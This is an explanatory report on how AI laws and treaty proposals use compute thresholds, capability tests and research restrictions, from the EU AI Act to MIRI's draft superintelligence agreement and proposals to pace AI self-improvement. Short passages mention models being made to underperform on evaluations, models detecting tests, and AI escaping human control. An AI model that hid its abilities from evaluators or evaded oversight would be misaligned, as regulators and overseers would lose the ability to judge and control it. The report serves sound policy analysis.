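The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a powerful jet engine that engineers could build into civilian or military aircraft. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold. It must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

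A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the Commission may consider the number of parameters, benchmark results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that fall below the threshold but may still warrant designation.

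A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is one test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that the model must also be usable for many tasks, so the rules don't cover a weather-forecasting model, however much compute its training used.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) had written in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the main threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments wanted an update. Amendments in July postponed other parts of the Act but left its core requirements unchanged, according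 to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

American rules have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, or above 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A California bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. California passed a milder law in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It also uses 10^26 operations, and it counts those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York followed with a similar law in December 2025.

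South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the computing threshold to a government decree, so ministers can change it without going back to parliament. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations. China's draft export catalogue uses the same number as one of three alternative tests.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Crossing the threshold brings extra duties under all these laws, but under the treaty proposals it can make the training illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and finds that four set numerical thresholds. The "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both set the ban at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. *An International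 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest limit, 10^24.

| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 | Does DeepSeek-V3 cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, general-purpose model** | 10^23 (indicative) | Documentation and copyright duties | In force | Yes |
| **EU, systemic risk** | 10^25 | Risk assessment and incident reports | In force | No |
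| **US Executive Order 14110** | 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked | No |
| **California, 2025 law** | 10^26 | Safety disclosures and incident reports | In force | No |
| **South Korea** | 10^26 | Risk management | In force | No |
| **Scher and colleagues** | 10^22 / 10^24 | Approval and monitoring / ban | Proposal | Yes, both |
| **Al Ramiah and colleagues** | 10^25 | Ban | Proposal | No |
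| **Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre** | 10^25 / 10^27 | Licence / ban | Proposals | No |

Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of computing clusters at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, a cluster at the lower cap would need just over three years to reach 10^27 operations, and one at the higher cap would need about four months. Even if someone broke the treaty openly, a speed cap would give other governments time to react.

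### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a later version of the institute's draft treaty. Under this version, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the training in writing. In MIRI's earlier version, a single international agency reviewed these projects, and the developer could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days.

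The draft counts either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a developer might otherwise try to lower the count by arguing that an 8-bit operation is worth only half a 16-bit one.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from running those models, but think that one could prevent large modifications. For instance, a company could keep using DeepSeek-V3 but could add only about 3 per cent to the computing power used in its original training.

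Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days, to prevent secret training. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a job, or if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect them. The later version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, to make it harder to spread illegal training across many small sites.

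Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips, working on 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The cluster rule would therefore make it impractically slow to train a banned model from scratch. But at the same rate the chips would reach 10^23 operations in 73 days, so someone could illegally train an old model further in that time without having to declare any chips.

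Small clusters are also hard to find. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Those 100 chips could reach the 10^24 limit in about four months. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants instead, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even much larger sites could be hidden.

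The draft's numerical limits are unusually easy to change. The head of the agreement's technical body could alter the training limits or the cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council had 15 states and decided by majority in the earlier version, while in the later one it starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto. Under the later version, if a new training method made training runs of 10^24 operations dangerous, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limit to 10^23, but either government could restore the old limit after 30 days by withholding its approval.

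Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit below the computing power used to train the best models of 2025 for the same reason, to leave a margin for error.

### Does compute track capability?

The same kind of model generally gets better when developers give it more compute and data, but compute is a much less reliable way to compare models of different designs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an Austrian regulator's estimate cited in Digital Magazin. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later, took less than a tenth as much compute, and did better on most benchmarks. The EU's threshold lies between the two, so the EU presumes systemic risk only for the weaker model.

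Algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods, is part of the explanation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The table applies that rate to the draft agreement over two years.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3** | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
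| **Status under the 10^24 ban** | Illegal | Illegal | Legal with approval |
| **Limit needed to keep out the same capabilities** | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

The cluster rule's threshold would have to fall at the same pace, from 16 chips to fewer than two, and inspectors would soon be looking for single computers. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress in one step. For this reason, the draft also restricts research on training methods.

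The EU's threshold, by contrast, faces pressure to rise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the compute used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, and cites a study that recommends raising the EU figure to 10^26. The Act is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, but a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary ones. A fixed threshold would also weaken the draft agreement, which is meant to prevent certain capabilities from existing at all, because more of those capabilities would become possible below the limit. Negotiators need to agree on which of these purposes a limit serves before they can decide whether to raise or lower it.

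One proposed remedy is "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 3.7 × 10^23 operations in 2026 would count as 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The result depends on the performance test used, and algorithms may have improved three times as fast at programming as at translation.

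A developer can also get around a compute limit through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 answers, most of them from its reasoning model R1. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, a fiftieth of the level at which the draft agreement's monitoring begins. The small model still picks up some skills that took the larger one over 10^24 operations to learn.

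Lawmakers have tried to deal with this. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the compute that a developer spends on generating training data, but this is a small part of the compute used to train the teacher. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but it would still exempt a project as small as the one above.

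Users can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute when they run it. Suppose someone has DeepSeek-V3 attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, writing 10,000 tokens each time, and keeps the best answer. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so the attempts take about 7.4 × 10^17 operations. This is less than a four-millionth of the training compute, and none of it counts towards any threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that normally needs 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 with enough compute at run time. The paper gives no measurement for that figure, but a much smaller reduction would be enough to bring a model under the EU's limit.

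Falling prices show how fast AI capabilities spread. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop. These are the costs of running models, and they also reflect cheaper chips, so they do not measure training compute directly. They do suggest that a compute threshold is best at catching the first model to reach a capability, because models that match it two years later may be far too cheap to notice.

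### Thresholds based on what a model can do

If compute is an unreliable stand-in for capability, a law could limit capability directly. Leading AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies, which commit them to stronger safeguards once a model passes a stated level of risk. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

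These thresholds describe the danger much better than a count of operations does. Their drawback as legal tests is that the company writes the threshold, chooses the evaluations and grades its own results. Bommasani and colleagues warn about this, citing a New York City law on automated hiring tools that let employers decide for themselves whether they were covered. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted the audit the law requires. Under a treaty, rival governments would be unlikely to trust each other's companies to assess themselves.

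Outside evaluators can repeat the tests, which is an advantage over training compute because nobody can work that out from the finished model. But evaluators have to guess how much help to give a model, such as whether to allow one attempt or a thousand and whether to provide tools. The missile control regime has the same difficulty with range, and handles it by assuming full tanks and the best flight path. Evaluators could likewise assume a generous amount of help, but there is no agreed maximum for a model as there is for a fuel tank.

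A developer that wants to stay under a capability limit also has a reason to make its model look weak. It could train the model to fail questions about pathogens and restore the ability afterwards. A government that suspected this would need access to the weights and training records. The test results alone would not show what the model could do, just as a radar track of one short flight could not show a missile's maximum range.

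A definition can also compare models with the best ones, so that it doesn't need a new number each year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it trails the best current performance by a year or less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, requires a model to outperform all those that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

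The two definitions sound almost the same, but they would cover different models if progress stalled. Few new models would then outperform the year-old ones, so the Forum's definition would cover very few. The other definition would cover more and more models as other developers reached a standard that was no longer rising.

When progress is fast, both definitions can stop covering a model that is still dangerous, which matters more for a treaty than for an audit. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent can still do so 18 months later, even if it no longer meets the definition because better models exist. Both definitions also depend largely on general ability, so they could miss a model trained only on genetic data, which might write poor English and still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

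Capability thresholds need a measure that stays useful as models improve, and current measures quickly become outdated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

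METR needed new, harder tasks to get that result, and it used tasks whose answers it can check. Work that calls for judgement is harder to score, though models are improving at such work too. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so human performance is becoming less useful as a measure. If a law set its limit at 40 hours, the best public models would pass it in about two months on the current trend, possibly before officials had agreed on the test.

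### Compute first, evaluation second

Because the two methods fail in different ways, many researchers want to combine them. Pistillo and colleagues would use compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, while Bommasani and colleagues would accept it only as an initial screen. Under a combined approach, developers would report any training run that used more than a certain number of operations, and evaluators would then test those models for specific abilities, such as finding security flaws or planning the production of a pathogen. The strictest rules would apply only to models that did well on these tests.

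The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure. Its schedules determine which chemicals a factory must declare, while other criteria define a chemical weapon. With this arrangement, the compute threshold matters less, because a harmless model above it requires some tests and paperwork but is not banned. The threshold can therefore be fairly low. Most universities and small companies would still fall below it, because training at that scale costs millions of dollars.

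The main objection is that the compute threshold, which determines which models are evaluated, is the weakest part of the system. A distilled model, or a small one trained on genetic data, can fall below the threshold and never be evaluated. Developers could also train several models just under the limit and combine their answers. The EU's scientific panel is a sensible response because it can issue an alert about a model of any size, but it has to know about the model first.

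Filtering AI models by computing power also depends on honest reporting. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari finds that European, American and British policies all rely on figures that developers supply themselves, with no independent technical check. Cloud billing records could already provide such a check for rented chips. Meters built into chips would cover those that aren't rented, but he cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use.

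Another problem is that evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and by then thieves could steal the weights or the developer's own staff could be using it. A government can accept this for most misuse risks, as long as testing comes before release. But it doesn't work for the danger Scher and colleagues want to prevent, so their draft sets a flat ban above the monitored range. The draft still leaves some room for evaluation within that range, where the technical body could pause a project if the model showed worrying abilities during training.

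### Regulating developers instead of models

A law could also apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, without defining the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. Much of the risk depends on things that testing a model cannot reveal, such as how well the company protects the model's weights, what its staff do with unreleased models, and who can overrule a safety team. Company-wide rules would also make it pointless to split training among several smaller models.

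Deciding which companies should count is difficult. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, because DeepSeek built an influential model with a small organisation, and OpenAI and Anthropic also had fairly few employees. The same measures would cover a supermarket chain that was only trying out AI. Spending on AI development would be a better guide, but companies can move that spending to a subsidiary or a partner abroad.

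California's 2025 law sets thresholds for both the model and the company. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only if the developer and its affiliates have combined annual revenue over $500 million. This protects small firms, but it would also exempt a start-up with billions from investors and no product yet from the heavier duties, even if its model were as capable as any other.

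Neither kind of rule works well for published weights. A company can comply fully, release a model's weights and go out of business, and the model will still be on thousands of computers whose owners aren't regulated as developers.

A treaty would also have to cover government laboratories, which have no revenue and often have secret budgets. States could declare these laboratories by name, as Germany declared its aircraft factories after 1926. Inspectors would still need a measure of compute or capability to decide which models to examine.

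## Research exemptions in AI laws and treaty proposals

Negotiators of a treaty that limits AI models must also decide how to treat the research that produces them. Older treaties limited research by quantity, stage of work or declared purpose, and none of these methods suits AI well.

Training a frontier model is an experiment, because developers can't confidently predict what the model will be able to do, but it also yields a finished product. The ABM Treaty's negotiators could draw a line between laboratory and field testing because a missile defence laser is useless until it leaves the laboratory, whereas a model can write malicious code in the data centre where it was trained.

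An AI model cannot be limited to a small, harmless sample as a nerve agent can. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for about two months. If those chips ran the model at a tenth of the efficiency they reached in training, they could generate about 900,000 tokens a second, enough for 18,000 copies producing 50 tokens a second each. Sending the weights to another data centre costs almost nothing. A declared research purpose also gives little reassurance, because the company can start selling the model the next day.

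### The two research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development work on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

The Act's exclusion for scientific research covers only models that have no other purpose. The Act does not apply to a model that a university builds to study how neural networks learn, but it may apply once the university also uses the model to answer students' questions about fees.

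The exclusion for pre-release work ends when the developer first supplies the model commercially, even free of charge, or puts a system based on the model to its intended use. It never covers tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a recruitment tool on real applicants.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk and uses it only to write code and run experiments for its next model. The company could claim that the model's sole purpose is research. But the Act's preamble discusses "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, and work on the next commercial model looks more like the product-oriented kind.

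The company has a stronger case under the exclusion for work before release, but that exclusion may not apply either. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service by using it itself, and an internal coding assistant is arguably such a system. Under the preamble, the model inside it then counts as being on the market, unless it is used for purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties".

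A company that uses a model to help build its next product could argue that the model isn't essential to that product, because its engineers would have built it without the model, only more slowly. A regulator could reply that the model wrote most of the code.

The Act does require providers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as from use. But its rules for models apply to providers who place models on the market, so a company that never releases a model has a good argument that they don't apply to it. A company could probably have its strongest model do research for months before most of these duties applied.

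### Restricted research in the draft superintelligence treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models but restrict much of the research that could improve them, whereas most weapons treaties ban a weapon and leave room for research. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the later version, concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a compute limit would not stay effective for long without such restrictions.

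The earlier version restricts five classes of research. *Article VIII*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, lists them. The later version narrows several of these classes.

| Restricted in the earlier version | Example | In the later version |
|---|---|---|
| **Better methods for creating frontier models** | A training algorithm that needs half as much data | Only large gains, and only for general-purpose systems |
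| **Training spread over many sites, or suited to consumer hardware** | Training over home internet connections | Only if it could lead to superintelligence outside monitored sites, or is meant to evade the compute limits |
| **AI that does not use machine learning** | Programs written as logical rules | No separate class, but still covered if it could lead to superintelligence |
| **Better manufacturing of AI chips** | Denser memory | Kept |
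| **Faster or more efficient AI chips** | A chip that uses half the electricity | Kept |

Some of this research would make models more capable, while some would mainly make violations harder to detect. For example, more efficient chips use less electricity, so a secret data centre that used them would be easier to hide.

The definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts. Finding a way to get much better answers from an old model by running it a thousand times would arguably not be restricted research. But Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban needs to cover advances in running models as well as in training them, so the definition seems narrower than they intended.

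### Controlled work, banned work and who decides

Under the version in *If Anyone Builds It*, an international agency's Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review, and prevent banned research. The article gives no criterion for telling the two apart, so a chip designer could learn from it that work on efficient AI chips is restricted, but not whether it is banned.

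The ban also covers funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing banned research. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and each government should be responsible for its part.

Every member state would send a representative to the division, which could interpret the categories and propose changes to them. The head of the agency could also change the categories under the same 30-day emergency power that applies to the compute limits, so a laboratory's work could be banned and then become legal again within months. In MIRI's earlier version, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours before voting on whether to keep the change.

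This flexibility is reasonable because any list of dangerous algorithms would soon be out of date. But a doctoral student choosing a four-year project could not be sure of being allowed to finish it.

### Carve-outs for safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars

Both versions allow carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the agency considers safe. A carve-out can permit supervised training above the level that is normally banned, or create a presumption that the agency will approve smaller monitored projects. The version by Scher and colleagues drops the earlier requirement of a two-thirds council vote and lets the technical body grant a carve-out itself unless the United States or China objects.

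These carve-outs apply to the amount of training, not to research on new methods. In the later version, monitored training may use only techniques on an approved list. A self-driving car company could therefore get permission for a very large training run and still be unable to use a better algorithm its engineers had invented.

The later version adds a broader exemption for research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive abilities. It is hard to judge in advance whether research will meet that condition. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer design behind today's language models but tested it mainly on translation. An official that year might well have classified the paper as research on an application.

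### What inspectors could check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for enforcing such restrictions but does not decide which research they should cover. Scher is more optimistic about enforcement at organisations that declare themselves than at secret projects. At a declared company, AI tools could scan code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the tools had scanned all the code and had not been fooled.

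Inspectors could also check training runs on monitored computers for unfamiliar methods. A secret group that had invented a better algorithm would then have trouble using it on the largest clusters.

Small experiments are much harder to find. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power, or about 10^21 operations. The draft agreement requires declarations only above 16 chips and 10^22 operations, so they could have done that work undeclared. They would find it harder to tell whether their ideas worked on large models, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale.

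Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Testing models could also reveal violations, because an unexplained jump in ability would suggest forbidden research. But inspectors can't test a model they don't know about, and models can increasingly detect tests.

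A ban might work fairly well even if some violations went undetected. Scher estimates that outlawing the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of today's progress would take at least ten years. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments would enforce the ban.

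How well inspectors can monitor research also depends on who does it. Perhaps tens of thousands of people now have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, though monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

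### An exemption for an international consortium

Some proposals for a global cap on training compute would exempt one laboratory. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to train models above the cap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. A draft treaty that Miotti co-wrote sets a cap but doesn't mention the consortium.

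Opponents of the exemption argue that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and that this applies to an international laboratory as much as to a company or an army. They say that countries will want to train above the cap themselves if doing so is safe, and that the consortium shouldn't do it either if it is unsafe. They also think governments would accept a rule without exceptions more readily than one that lets a favoured group continue.

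The argument is persuasive if the main danger is an AI system that escapes human control, but less so if it is misuse or a race between rivals. A consortium without competitors could stop when a test went badly, and it could protect a single set of model weights better than ten companies could each protect their own. There is precedent for concentrating dangerous research at a few sites, since the World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep live smallpox virus.

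But unlike those laboratories, which know what they store, a consortium training a more capable model than any before it would not know what it was making. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, alongside years of success in solving safety problems, so they would consider something like a consortium, but only after much of the safety research is done.

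### When AI systems do the research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

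In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good response. They consider the claims uncertain but want the government to prepare now, with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for legislation that includes speed limits on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day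 wait, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental.

The length of the wait greatly affects how long each model can help build its successor. If a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, each model could help for 106 days with a 14-day wait, but only 30 with a 90-day wait. Research would continue during the wait, but staff would have to use the previous model.

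The waiting period nearly reverses the EU exclusions. During it, a company could use its new model to draft contracts or study diseases, but not to do the internal research that the EU Act largely exempts. The rule combines a capability threshold with a purpose test: it applies only to models that advance the frontier, and it restricts their use according to what the work is for.

That purpose would often be unclear. If the model fixes a fault in software that handles training data, it may be doing maintenance or improving its successor. A company could also use an unfinished copy before training officially ends, unless the rule covers unfinished copies too. Amodei also wants the law to require outside evaluators with the same access as employees. They could examine logs and question engineers, which would make the rule easier to enforce than the EU exclusions.

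There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up this research. METR found that as of October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, notes that sceptics attribute much of the gain to rapidly growing spending on computing power. The sceptics also point out that Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version of METR's report.

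According to the essay, humans must stay in control of AI development, but fear of AI self-improvement could lead governments to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. Amodei's proposal largely avoids this problem because it delays only one use of a new model.

Other critics want much more than a delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts think the proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until new safety rules are in place. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban covers creating superintelligence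 as well as deploying it (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), so a system kept inside a laboratory would still be illegal.

### Academic freedom and free speech

Restrictions on research threaten academic freedom far more than a waiting period does. Under MIRI's draft, a professor could break the law by teaching students a banned method. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions can be narrow and do negligible harm outside AI, though they admit the rules may have to be fairly broad within the field.

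They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). The conference shows that scientists will sometimes accept limits, but its rules were voluntary, and regulators relaxed them within a few years as the risks came to look smaller. The AI restrictions would be compulsory and might last for decades.

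Monitoring researchers also gives governments a tool for repression, as Scher acknowledges. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, which they consider a greater threat to freedom. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or far off.

In the United States, a ban on publishing could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the Act's default secrecy.

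Applying the doctrine to AI would be harder to defend. Government laboratories did most of the work on nuclear weapons design, whereas many thousands of students and company engineers already read and write papers on machine learning. Export controls exempt published work partly for this reason. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding. Withholding public money would probably be easier to defend in court than banning a paper.

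### Harm to safety research

Safety research often produces methods that also make models more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Developing a similar technique would probably count as restricted research under the draft treaty, because it would improve the methods used to create frontier models.

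Supporters of a slowdown reply that researchers can learn a great deal from existing models. In September Amodei called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and argued that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Rodriguez (2026) also points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that scientists could keep studying existing models if companies stopped building stronger ones. The draft treaty's agency could also fund safety research through voluntary contributions from governments.

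This reply is more convincing for a slowdown than for a decades-long halt. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder safety problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which researchers could not build or study during a halt. They accept this limit on research because they think humanity could not recover from a failure in a system that powerful.
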